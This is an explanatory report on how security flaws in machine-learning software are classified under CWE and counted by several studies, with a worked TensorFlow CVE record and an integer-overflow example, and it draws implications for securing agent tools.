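# Common weakness classes in machine-learning software and what they mean for securing agent tools

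## What is a weakness class, and what counts as machine-learning software?

Machine-learning software is the code that trains machine-learning models, stores them, runs them and connects them to other programs. It ranges from libraries that multiply matrices to small servers that let a chatbot read a calendar. Nearly all of it is ordinary code, mostly in C++ and Python, and it contains flaws that such programs have had for decades. These include writes outside the memory a program set aside, file loaders that run code hidden in a file, and web servers that pass untrusted text to the operating system's command line.

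Security researchers have recorded flaws like these in public lists since 1999, so anyone securing a new kind of program can start by checking what went wrong in similar ones. The new programs here are agent tools, which are functions that a language model can call to act on files, databases, networks or other programs. Judging whether the older flaws are a good guide to those in agent tools depends partly on counting them, and the counts depend on how people label the flaws they find.

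### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the standard catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw resulting from a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the component. An exploit is the input or program used to take advantage of a vulnerability.

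If a function reads the first item of a list without checking that the list has any items, the missing check is a weakness. If a library release contains that function, and an outsider can crash the program by passing it an empty list, that release has a vulnerability. The exploit is the empty list, along with any script that delivers it. In a program that only receives lists its own author built, the same missing check is a weakness but not a vulnerability, at least until someone connects the program to a network.

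TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, had almost exactly this problem several times in 2021. Three advisories (published notices of a flaw that name the affected package and versions) describe vulnerabilities that appeared within six months and came from more or less one weakness. The May advisory, which CERT.dk's *ghsa-4p4p-www8-8fv9* (2021) reproduces, concerns an operation that read the first element of a "shape" argument without checking the argument first. The August advisory covers a missing check for empty input in a different operation. The November advisory, OSV's *GHSA-vwhq-49r4-gj9v* (2021), covers a closely related error in a third operation, which caused a crash.

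A weakness class is a group of similar weaknesses. For example, memory-safety errors occur when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and injection flaws occur when a program builds a command or query from untrusted data and part of that data acts as instructions. The boundaries of these classes are imprecise. MITRE's *CWE-119*, the entry for access outside a memory buffer, notes that "memory safety" is not a formal term and that practitioners probably disagree about what it covers.

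### The levels of the CWE catalogue

The current version of the catalogue is CWE 5.0. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it was released on 28 October 2026 and has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses. The other entries help people navigate the catalogue. They include "groupings", which collect weaknesses that share some characteristic. MITRE called these "categories" until October, when it changed the word because people kept confusing categories with classes. A grouping is not a weakness. For example, MITRE labels its *CWE Grouping* (2014) on faulty pointer use "prohibited" for assignment to real flaws.

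Weaknesses are grouped into four levels of abstraction. A pillar, the most abstract, is a theme such as "incorrect calculation". A class is narrower but usually still independent of any language or technology. A base weakness is detailed enough to identify specific ways to detect and prevent it. A variant is specific to a particular language, technology or kind of resource. The branch below follows MITRE's *CWE-118* at the top and *CWE-122* at the bottom.

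| Level | Entry | What narrows at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime | Any resource, any mistake in managing it |
| Class | CWE-118, Incorrect Access of Indexable Resource | The program reaches the resource by an index or pointer |
| Class | CWE-119, Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer | The resource is a memory buffer |
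| Base | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | The operation is a write |
| Variant | CWE-122, Heap-based Buffer Overflow | The write runs past the end of a buffer on the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs |

The branch has two classes in a row, so the levels are not evenly spaced. The catalogue is not a strict tree either, because CWE-122 also sits under a second base weakness, CWE-788, which covers any access after the end of a buffer. MITRE's real-world examples of CWE-122 include a machine-learning product that calculated integer bounds by rounding floating-point values, and so could write past the end of its buffer.

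"Class" is the technical term for one level of CWE, but a weakness class in the everyday sense can include entries from any level. The distinction matters when someone labels a flaw, because MITRE prefers base and variant entries for labeling and discourages the class entries CWE-118, CWE-119 and CWE-20 (improper input validation). People still use class-level labels, although these leave out most of what a programmer would need to fix the flaw.

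### How a flaw gets a number and a score

CWE is a numbered list of types of mistake. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE also operates, is a numbered list of individual flaws in particular products. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the CVE numbers. Many are software companies that number flaws in their own products, while GitHub, the code-hosting company, numbers flaws in open-source projects on its site. A CVE record usually links to an advisory in which the maintainers explain the flaw and the repair, but not every project publishes advisories. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined five popular frameworks and found that only TensorFlow kept security advisories within its own project.

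The severity score normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines several judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. For years, flaws often had two scores, one from the numbering authority and one that the US standards agency NIST added in the National Vulnerability Database, its enriched copy of the CVE list. The volume then became too much for NIST. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher again, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every record. It also stopped routinely issuing its own score where the numbering authority had already given one, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A growing share of flaws therefore have a score from only one organisation, which is sometimes the one that wrote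 the software.

### One record, line by line

The August 2021 flaw in TensorFlow is CVE-2021-37676. Its official record is MITRE's *Reference binding to nullptr in shape inference in TensorFlow* (2021), which is short enough to go through in full.

The identifier consists of a year and a serial number. GitHub, the numbering authority, reserved it on 29 July 2021 and published the record on 12 August.

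The flaw is in TensorFlow's `SparseFillEmptyRows` operation, which puts a default value into the empty rows of a sparse tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a sparse tensor stores only the entries that hold a value. Before TensorFlow computes a result, it works out the result's dimensions from those of the inputs, a step called shape inference. The weakness is that the shape-inference code for this operation did not check that its inputs were non-empty.

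The flaw affects all versions before 2.3.4, versions from 2.4.0 up to but not including 2.4.3, and versions from 2.5.0 up to but not including 2.5.1. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.6.0 and copied the fix into the three older release lines that they still supported.

An attacker who supplies an empty tensor can make the program bind a reference to a null pointer, which means treating an address where nothing is stored as if it held a value. In C++ this is "undefined behavior", meaning the language standard places no limit on what happens next. The most likely outcome is a crash.

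GitHub classified the weakness as CWE-824, Access of Uninitialized Pointer. This is a loose fit, because a null pointer is not the same as an uninitialized one and has its own entry, CWE-476. MITRE's *CWE-824* also marks this weakness as "resultant", meaning that it typically follows from another weakness. The number in the record therefore identifies the bad pointer, while the mistake a programmer would correct appears only in the description.

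**Score.** The record has 7.8, "High", under CVSS version 3.1. The number follows from eight judgements. GitHub judged that the attacker needs local access and low privileges, that the attack is not complex and needs no action by a user, and that the damage stays within the component. The other three judgements rate the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, all of them as high. CVSS gives each answer a weight, and when the damage stays within the component the arithmetic is:

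- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83
- Score = 5.87 + 1.83 ≈ 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8

Most of the score comes from the three "high" ratings for damage, which are debatable. The same code would score differently under other assumptions. If the worst an attacker can do is crash the program, confidentiality and integrity drop to "none" and the formula gives 5.5, which is "Medium". If instead a server runs this operation on tensors that strangers send over a network, the access weight rises from 0.55 to 0.85 and the original 7.8 becomes 8.8.

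Other databases rate and classify the flaw differently. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-37676* (2021) rates it "Low" and lists its type as "Insufficient validation". Cybersecurity Help's *Input validation error in TensorFlow* (2021) rates it "Medium", classifies it as CWE-20, and assumes a remote attacker who can do only slight harm to availability. OSV's *GHSA-v768-w7m9-2vmm* (2021), a copy of the GitHub advisory, now includes a second score of 8.5 under the newer CVSS 4.0. Someone counting weaknesses will therefore file this flaw under memory safety or input validation depending on which database they use, and neither choice is exactly a mistake.

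### Five layers of machine-learning software

It helps to sort the software by what it does, because the work decides both the language and the source of the input.

| Layer | Examples | Usual languages | Who supplies the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical libraries | TensorFlow, PyTorch | C++ beneath a Python interface | The programmer who calls the library, and through that program anyone who sends it data |
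| Model-file loaders | PyTorch's `torch.load`, llama.cpp | Python, C++ | Whoever made the model file, often a stranger who uploaded it to a public site |
| Training and serving systems | MLflow, vLLM | Python, with some C++ | Colleagues who submit jobs, and clients on the network |
| Applications and agent frameworks | LangChain | Python, TypeScript | End users, the documents the application fetches, and the model's own output |
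| Agent tools | The filesystem and Git servers published with the Model Context Protocol | TypeScript, Python | A language model, which writes the arguments |

The programming language matters because it limits which mistakes are possible. Lai and colleagues counted about 2.26 million lines of C and C++ in TensorFlow against 0.69 million of Python, and 1.21 million against 0.78 million in PyTorch. Keras, a library with a simpler interface for building models, had no C or C++. In C and C++, the programmer has to keep reads and writes inside a buffer, which Python normally handles automatically. But a Python program that calls TensorFlow also runs C++ code, and MITRE warns generally that a safe language's interface to native code may still allow overflows.

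A project can span more than one layer. PyTorch is a numerical library that also loads model files, and llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, loads and serves models. A flaw belongs to the layer that matches what the faulty code does.

Many agent tools connect to the model through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. When a model calls a tool, the application running the model sends the MCP server the tool's name and the arguments the model wrote. The server runs the matching function and returns the result, which the application normally adds to the text the model reads next. The message doesn't record where the arguments came from, so a file name the user typed looks the same as one the model picked up from a web page.

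What counts as "machine-learning software" is partly a matter of taste. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the TensorFlow flaw CVE-2021-37676 on the grounds that TensorFlow is a core AI framework. Lai and colleagues count OpenCV among their five deep-learning frameworks, although it is an image-processing library that many programs without machine learning use. A broader definition brings in more flaws of whatever kinds the added libraries have.

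The other boundary is between the code and the trained model. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered, that leads a model to a wrong answer even though the surrounding program works as intended. This report excludes such failures, although CWE covers them in CWE-1039, which the CWE Program (2025) revised substantially in version 4.17. Since April 2026, CWE has also had a view that collects weaknesses related to AI products. The report excludes these failures because they can't be repaired the way a missing check can. Somebody can add the check at a specific place in the source code, and the affected versions end at the release that contains the repair. A model's tendency to misread altered photographs is spread across its weights, so no single line corrects it. Prompt injection, which is text that a language model is given as data but follows as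 instructions, involves both the model and the code. The tendency to follow such text comes from training, but the tool that then passes the model's output to a command line is code that somebody can fix.

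## Which weakness classes are found most often, and why do the counts disagree?

The counts disagree mostly because researchers look at different software. In numerical libraries such as TensorFlow, researchers mostly find memory errors, arithmetic errors and missing input checks. In programs built around language models since late 2022, researchers mostly find path traversal (using a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended directory), injection flaws and faulty access control.

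Most of the numbers come from four studies. These cover different software, use different sources of flaws, have different cutoff dates and label flaws in different ways, so their rankings can't be compared directly.

### Counts in numerical libraries

For *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2023), Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched the descriptions of all commits (recorded code changes) up to 1 September 2021 in seven libraries: TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn, mlpack, pandas, NumPy and SciPy. Security-related keywords matched 5,609 commits, which the researchers read by hand, keeping 683 as vulnerability fixes. They list only 36 CVE numbers, all for TensorFlow. For most of the 683, then, the researchers judged from the code change that the flaw was a vulnerability, and it's possible that no attacker could ever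 have reached it.

The largest group is "memory", with 226 flaws (33%), followed by "numeric" with 198 (28.9%) and "buffer" with 96 (14%). The remaining flaws are 54 uses of uninitialized resources, 47 concurrency errors and 62 others.

"Memory" is a misleading name for the first group. The totals for the seven libraries are 133 memory leaks, 51 null-pointer errors, 36 infinite loops and only 6 cases of use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A leak is memory that a program has finished with but never releases. It may slow the program down or make it run out of memory, but it doesn't make the program read or write anything it shouldn't. An infinite loop need not involve memory at all. Nearly half of the leaks (64) are in NumPy, where programmers have to release Python objects by hand from C code.

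The "buffer" group is a better starting point for estimating how often these libraries read or write the wrong memory. The 96 buffer errors and 6 use-after-free cases make 102, or 15% of the total. Including the null-pointer errors, which usually just crash the program, brings the count to 153, or 22%.

The "numeric" group consists of 145 integer overflows, 30 cases of insufficient precision, 17 divisions by zero and 6 integer underflows. An integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2³¹ − 1, so a product of two tensor dimensions that exceeds this wraps around to a wrong value, often a negative one. If the program then uses that value as a buffer size, the arithmetic error becomes a memory error. Insufficient precision is less obviously a security problem because it mostly makes an answer slightly wrong. Shiri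 Harzevili and colleagues compared their results with an older study of general software. Leaks were the most common type in both, but integer overflow was less prominent in the older study. They attribute this difference to the heavy arithmetic in machine-learning libraries.

Lai and colleagues used a similar method on a larger scale. They combined 443 official CVE records with more than 10,360 code changes from five frameworks, up to 10 January 2023, and ended with 3,049 flaws. Of these, 2,154 were in TensorFlow, 563 in OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras. Because 71% of the flaws are TensorFlow's, the overall shares describe that library more than deep-learning software in general.

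The paper sorts the flaws by CWE pillar. Improper control of a resource was the most common, at 29.6%, followed by improper neutralization (24.7%), incorrect calculation (15.2%), poor adherence to coding standards (12.9%) and insufficient control-flow management (10.9%). These percentages are rough. Elsewhere the paper counts 112 control-flow flaws, which would be under 4% of the total.

In these frameworks, the "improper neutralization" pillar mostly covers code that failed to check the type or quantity of its input, such as a tensor with the wrong number of dimensions. The pillar accounts for a quarter of deep-learning flaws, but despite its name, only a minority of those are injection flaws such as command injection.

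### Counts in language-model software

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, started from reported flaws instead of code changes. They gathered 4,157 records from public databases, security companies and huntr, a website that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, records from before ChatGPT's release and records unrelated to their chosen projects, they read the remaining 597 by hand and kept 529, from 77 open-source projects.

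Path traversal is the most common class, with 121 flaws (22.9%). Injection accounts for 91 (17.2%), including 31 cases of cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a script that an attacker inserted into it. Improper access control accounts for 76 (14.4%). Another 43 (8.1%) let an outsider choose a resource that the program then uses, such as a web address that the server fetches for the attacker. The researchers put a further 98 flaws (18.5%) in a separate group that they call specific to language models.

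Of the 529 flaws, 210 are in applications and their front ends, 124 are in tools for logging and managing models, and 41 are in agent frameworks. Plugins and tool calling, the category closest to agent tools, have four flaws across three projects. The study therefore provides almost no direct evidence about the tools that models call, although it is good evidence about the web applications around models.

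The most recent of the four counts comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295. When they checked the 133 affected packages, 33 of them, with 35 advisories, had no real connection to language models. One was a general-purpose runtime for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. The paper ranks weaknesses across all 295 advisories, so about an eighth of its data is off topic.

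CWE-94 (code injection) is the most frequent entry, with 24 occurrences. CWE-77 (command injection) and CWE-502 (unsafe deserialization, or rebuilding program objects from untrusted bytes in a way that lets the bytes run code) have 22 each. CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) and CWE-79 (cross-site scripting) have 19 each, and CWE-22 (path traversal) has 18. The other four entries in the top ten are three types of resource exhaustion and SQL injection, in which untrusted text changes a database query. The set includes 99 different CWE numbers, and CWE-94 appears in only about 8% of the advisories.

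| Study | Software | Source of the flaws | Period | Number | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiri Harzevili and colleagues | Seven numerical and data libraries | Code changes, found by keyword and read by hand | To September 2021 | 683 | Memory 33%, numeric 28.9%, buffer 14% |
| Lai and colleagues | Five deep-learning frameworks, mostly TensorFlow | Code changes and CVE records | To January 2023 | 3,049 | Resource control 29.6%, neutralization 24.7%, calculation 15.2% |
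| Wang and colleagues | 77 language-model projects | Bug-bounty reports, CVE records, advisories | From late 2022 | 529 | Path traversal 22.9%, injection 17.2%, access control 14.4% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 133 packages whose advisories mention language models | GitHub advisories | January 2025 to January 2026 | 295 | CWE-94 (24), CWE-77 and CWE-502 (22 each) |

### Why the rankings differ

Most of the disagreement reflects real differences in the flaws each layer has. Wang and colleagues recorded nine reads or writes outside a buffer, plus six cases of memory corruption in code that parses model files. That is 15 of 529, or 3%, compared with 15% for the nearest equivalent in the seven numerical libraries. Labelling alone probably couldn't produce a gap that size, and differences in programming language explain it well. The numerical libraries contain a lot of C and C++, while the advisories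 that Shifat and colleagues collected mainly concern Python packages (162) and JavaScript packages (96). Conversely, NumPy won't have cross-site scripting flaws, because it doesn't serve web pages.

The layer can't explain all of the disagreement, because the two studies of language-model software also disagree with each other. Path traversal accounts for 22.9% of the flaws in one and appears in only about 6% of the advisories in the other. Part of the gap comes from how the flaws were counted. Wang's group combined several related CWE entries, while the 18 in the later study are for CWE-22 alone. The source of the flaws probably matters too. Of the 529 flaws in Wang's study, 348 came from huntr, where people choose what to look for with a payment in mind. Many of these are also recorded elsewhere, since the researchers removed hundreds of duplicates from the other databases and none from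 huntr. Path traversal is attractive to these hunters because they can demonstrate it with one request that returns a file it shouldn't. If huntr changed what it paid for, the ranking would probably change even if the software stayed the same.

A second study with a similar result would not settle this if it used the same reports. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) traced how flaws spread through 13,486 packages that depend on one another. It shares several authors with Wang's study, and 148 of its 180 flaws came from huntr.

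Counts depend on the years they cover because one project can have an unusual year. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 890 known flaws in the packages that 52 open language models import. Of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021, 200 were in TensorFlow. A single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws. Any count that includes TensorFlow and covers 2021 will be skewed toward the kinds of flaws TensorFlow had that year, and a count that starts in late 2022 will miss them.

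The two studies of numerical libraries show that counts depend heavily on the definition of a vulnerability. Both searched TensorFlow's history, but one found 250 flaws and the other found 2,154. The second search ran sixteen months longer, but TensorFlow had only 407 CVE records by the end of it, so officially recorded flaws account for only a small part of the difference. A broader search probably accounts for more. Lai and colleagues' keywords included "crash", "abort", "validation" and "shape check". People then read the results, but a search for "validation" is bound to find many validation flaws.

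The counts for integer overflow also disagree. It makes up 21% of the flaws in the first study and about 4% in the second, although the two studies share their largest library. Some of the difference comes from the other libraries in each set, since pandas alone contributed 34 overflows to the first. Some must also come from labeling, because Lai's group created its own categories for deep learning, such as "improper validation of tensor rank", and flaws filed there are not counted under a general heading.

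Those extra categories let us compare two labelling schemes on the same flaws. Among the flaws that Lai and colleagues consider specific to deep learning, 69% are missing checks on some property of a tensor and 28% are missing checks on an algorithm's parameters, so there is basically one problem under this scheme. The same flaws are spread more widely when sorted by CWE number: 24% are improper validation of a quantity, 21% general improper input validation, 19% division by zero, 10% reachable assertions (internal checks that outside input can trip, which stops the program) and 8% null-pointer errors. A programmer who saw only the CWE numbers might plan five repairs, but checking tensors at the point of entry would deal with most of the flaws.

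Which weakness ranks first can depend on whether related weaknesses are counted together. CWE-78, which covers operating-system commands, is a narrower form of CWE-77, which covers commands in general. Shifat and colleagues list them separately, with 19 and 22 occurrences respectively. Counted as one weakness, command injection would have up to 41 occurrences (fewer if some advisories list both CWEs) and would almost certainly overtake code injection, which has 24.

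People also disagree when they apply the same scheme. In a trial for Wang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labelled a tenth of the reports. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After they discussed the definitions, it rose to 0.91 on another tenth. That is a good result, but it measures only how consistently two people applied the rules they had agreed on. A different team could settle on other rules and agree with each other just as well.

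### When a consequence counts as a type

Several studies name denial of service as the most common type of flaw in machine-learning software. Denial of service means an attacker makes a program unavailable, usually by crashing it or keeping it busy. The term describes the effect of an attack but doesn't identify the mistake that made it possible.

In the dependency study by Liu and colleagues, denial of service is the most common class, with 262 of 890 flaws. It is followed by out-of-bounds access (62), buffer overflow (53), information exposure (50), null-pointer errors (46) and improper input validation (41). The labels came from Snyk, a company that keeps a database of flaws in open-source packages. Some of them overlap. The list separately counts 24 regular expressions, or text-matching patterns, that an attacker can make extremely slow, although this is one way to cause denial of service.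 Null-pointer errors usually cause a crash, which is also a denial of service. The empty-tensor flaw in TensorFlow, CVE-2021-37676, could be counted as denial of service, a null-pointer error or improper input validation.

The study has a second limitation as a guide to machine-learning software. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 flaws (71%). Django, a framework for building websites, and Ansible, a tool for administering computers, are counted because at least one of the 52 model repositories imports them. Importing a package doesn't mean running the flawed part, as Hu and colleagues point out about their own dependency data.

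Other rankings mix causes and consequences in the same way. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) lists denial of service as the most frequent vulnerability in the GitHub repositories it covers, followed by arbitrary code execution, remote code execution, use-after-free and buffer overflow. The last two are coding mistakes, while the first three are consequences that a buffer overflow can have. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists denial of service, improper input validation and buffer overflow as the leading types across machine-learning repositories. A single flaw could fit all three types if a program fails to check the length of an input, writes past the end of a buffer and crashes.

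These rankings are still useful to someone who runs a service and wants to know what to prepare for. An operator can expect a flaw in a numerical library to cause a crash, and can plan for crashes without knowing their causes. The rankings are much less useful to someone deciding which mistakes to look for in code.

### Seventeen types instead of 135

One response to the trouble with labels is to stop counting by CWE entry. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for applications built on "System One" models, which return a typed decision with a probability (for example, "allow, 0.93") instead of a chatbot's text. TypeSafe AI released the first public model of this kind, Jev, on 15 September 2026. By 26 November, the researchers had found 523 applications on GitHub that used such a model and had collected 1,359 vulnerabilities from advisories and public issue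 reports. The official CVE list had no records for these applications.

They assigned CWE numbers themselves and arrived at 135 different ones. They give several reasons for not using these directly as types:

- One number can cover different mistakes. CWE-863, incorrect authorization, fits an allowlist so broad that it skips a required check by the model. It also fits a program that accepts the model's verdict where a human was supposed to approve.
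- Similar mistakes can have different numbers. Failing to check that a model's answer has the right type is CWE-1287, while failing to check that its probabilities add up to one is CWE-1288.
- Some entries contain others. CWE-313, storing sensitive data unencrypted in a file, is a special case of CWE-312, storing it unencrypted anywhere.
- Some reports said too little about the cause for the researchers to choose a number.

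They therefore sorted the flaws into 17 types of their own and gave each flaw one main type. Sending sensitive data where it shouldn't go is the most common, with 202 flaws (15%). Exposure of private application state accounts for 174, incomplete policy enforcement for 172, and faulty authentication or faulty checks on where a request came from for 152. Unsafe handling of file paths accounts for only 29 (2%), unsafe execution and display of output for 27, and memory safety for 9.

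Li and colleagues kept a flaw only if it lay on a code path connected with the System One model, which excluded ordinary path traversals elsewhere in the same application. Their low figure therefore doesn't show that path traversal has nearly disappeared since Wang's count. The application as a whole could still have many such flaws.

Regrouping the flaws into 17 types makes it easier to see that these applications send out too much data, which a list of 135 numbers would hide. But comparing the types with the earlier studies requires going back to the individual flaws. The new types also share a problem with the older ones. "Private application state exposure" is closer to an outcome than to a mistake, and the researchers needed a second list, of 34 root causes, to explain how the exposure happened.

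They also rated the damage each flaw could do, and the most frequent types were among the least harmful. The two kinds of data exposure account for 376 flaws, but only 7 of these could do serious damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, compared with 276 flaws across the whole set. More than half of those 276 come from three other types: inadequate control of resources, incomplete enforcement of policy, and faulty authentication.

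### Does machine-learning software have weakness classes of its own?

Two of the four main studies seem to contradict each other on whether the field has weaknesses of its own. Wang and colleagues classified 18.5% of their flaws as specific to language models. Shifat and colleagues found "no evidence of new implementation-level weakness classes" and concluded that the field inherits existing software weaknesses.

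The contents of the 18.5% explain most of the disagreement. The largest group, 28 of the 98 flaws, is unsafe deserialization when a program loads a model file. This coding error is CWE-502, which also appears among the traditional flaws in the same study. Another 24 arise when a program trusts a model's output, and they are labeled as code injection (11), SQL injection (5), file manipulation (4), cross-site scripting (3) and server-side request forgery (1). For 16 more, mainly faulty access control in tools that manage models, the researchers write of "traditional attack vectors that take on new significance". They sorted flaws by what an attacker uses to get in, such as a model file, a prompt template or a model's answer, while Shifat's group sorted them by the mistake in the code, so the same flaw can count as new under the first method and old under the second.

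The choice also affects the ranking. If flaws with familiar names are moved back to their usual classes, injection is almost as common as path traversal.

| Class | As published | With the language-model flaws put back |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 121 (22.9%) | 124 (23.4%) |
| Injection | 91 (17.2%) | 117 (22.1%) |
| Improper access control | 76 (14.4%) | 89 (16.8%) |
| Unsafe deserialization | Not shown separately | At least 28 (5.3%) |

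The finding of no new classes is also limited because Shifat and colleagues worked from the CWE numbers already on the advisories, and whoever writes an advisory has to pick from the existing catalogue. A new kind of mistake would get the nearest available number, or a very general one, and would look old in the data. The researchers partly make this point when they complain that advisories have no field to show whether a model was involved. When Lai and colleagues labelled flaws by hand and were free to say that nothing fitted, they found no good match for almost 9% in the version of the catalogue they used. MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* describes a working group whose task is to find and fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI-related weaknesses.

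Much of the remaining dispute is about how specific a class has to be. Any new technology can produce new CWE variants, and here they include "improper validation of tensor rank" and accepting a model's verdict in place of a human's approval. One level up, these are cases of improper input validation and incorrect authorization, which are old. At the level where programmers usually choose a repair, none of the four studies shows a class of coding error that earlier software lacked. But untrusted data now comes from new places, and a programmer who knows all the old weaknesses can still miss one by not expecting a model file or a model's answer to be hostile.

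### Comparison with software in general

MITRE publishes a yearly ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses in all kinds of software. The latest edition came out in December 2025 (CISA, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, 2025) and is based on 39,080 CVE records (MITRE, *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, 2025). The ranking combines how often a weakness occurs with the average severity score of the flaws it causes, so a weakness can rank above others that occur more often.

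The top five weaknesses in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) are, in order, cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery (making a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended), missing authorization and out-of-bounds write. CyberMaterial's *MITRE Lists Top 25 Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the rest of the top ten as path traversal, use-after-free, out-of-bounds read, operating-system command injection and code injection.

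Five of the ten most frequent weaknesses in Shifat and colleagues' count of language-model advisories are also in the general top ten: code injection, operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and SQL injection. The main difference is unsafe deserialization, which ties for second among the language-model advisories but is absent from the general top ten. Conversely, cross-site request forgery ranks third in the general list, but Wang and colleagues found only 15 cases among 529.

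Numerical libraries share the general list's memory-safety weaknesses but few of its web weaknesses. Arithmetic errors are also more prominent in these libraries. Integer overflow is the most common weakness in the count of seven libraries, but it ranks only fifth among the runners-up to the general Top 25 in MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* (2025).

None of these rankings shows which weaknesses attackers use. MITRE analyzes that separately, using a catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, which it contrasts with the flaws that developers and researchers report most often. Cross-site scripting, first on the main list, had seven entries in that catalogue, while cross-site request forgery and missing authorization, third and fourth on the list, had none.

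A count also gives every flaw the same weight, however many programs it affects. Hu and colleagues traced one deserialization flaw, CVE-2023-6730, in the widely used `transformers` library. It could reach 1,336 other packages through chains of dependencies, although only those that call the faulty code are at risk. The flaw adds one to the count for CWE-502, the same as a flaw in a program that nobody else uses.

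## How does a missing check become a memory-safety error?

Many memory-safety errors in numerical libraries start with an unchecked number, often the size of an array. The program uses that number to work out how much memory it needs or where to read. If the number is wrong, the program reads or writes in the wrong place. The missing check and the bad memory access can be many lines apart, sometimes in different functions.

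### From a Python call to a C++ loop

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the layers between a user's Python code and the C++ code beneath it. The lowest layer consists of kernels, C or C++ functions that each carry out one operation on one kind of processor. Bindings translate Python arguments into C++ values and call the right kernel. The documented Python functions sit above the bindings, and some check their arguments while others just pass them on. Python code can also call the bindings directly, so a check in the documented function doesn't protect the kernel from those calls.

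The simplified kernel below fills a table with zeros. It reads the number of rows and columns from the shape the caller passed, multiplies them to get the number of elements, reserves a buffer of that size, and writes to it row by row.

```
int rows = shape[0];
int cols = shape[1];
int count = rows * cols;
if (count <= 0) return error;
float* out = new float[count];
for (int r = 0; r < rows; r++)
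    for (int c = 0; c < cols; c++)
        *out++ = 0;
```

These variables are signed 32-bit integers, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Suppose the caller asks for 65,536 rows and 65,537 columns. Each number fits easily, but the product doesn't, and the processor keeps only its lowest 32 bits:

- True count: 65,536 × 65,537 = 4,295,032,832
- Lost in 32 bits: 2³² = 4,294,967,296
- Stored count: 4,295,032,832 − 4,294,967,296 = 65,536

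The stored count is greater than zero, so the check passes. At four bytes per element, the program reserves 262,144 bytes for a table that needs about 17.2 billion. The loops still use the original dimensions and try to write all 4.3 billion elements. Each row has 65,537 elements and the buffer holds 65,536, so the last element of the first row falls outside the buffer.

The same check would have caught some other oversized tables. A table of 50,000 by 50,000 has 2.5 billion elements, which wraps to −1,794,967,296, and one of 65,536 by 65,536 wraps to exactly zero. The check rejects both. But adding one column to the second table produces a size that passes the check, so a programmer who tried only a few big numbers could easily conclude that the check was sound. The C++ standard also doesn't guarantee the wrapping. It leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that overflow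 never happens.

The caller can cause this without sending 17 gigabytes of data, because some operations take the shape as a separate argument, and a sparse tensor can have enormous dimensions while storing only a few values.

Each step has its own entry in the CWE catalogue:

| Step | What happens in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shape | The kernel sets no upper limit on the dimensions | CWE-1284, Improper Validation of Specified Quantity in Input |
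| Compute the count | The product wraps to 65,536 | CWE-190, Integer Overflow or Wraparound |
| Reserve the buffer | The program asks for 262,144 bytes | CWE-131, Incorrect Calculation of Buffer Size |
| Run the loop | The program writes past the end of the buffer | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write (on the heap, CWE-122) |

Another entry, CWE-680 (Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow), covers the combination. Someone writing an advisory could reasonably choose any of these numbers.

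In this example the program would probably crash, because the loop soon reaches addresses the operating system has not given the program. An overrun of a few bytes can be worse, because the program may keep running with altered data. An attacker who controls the extra bytes might be able to replace an address the program later jumps to.

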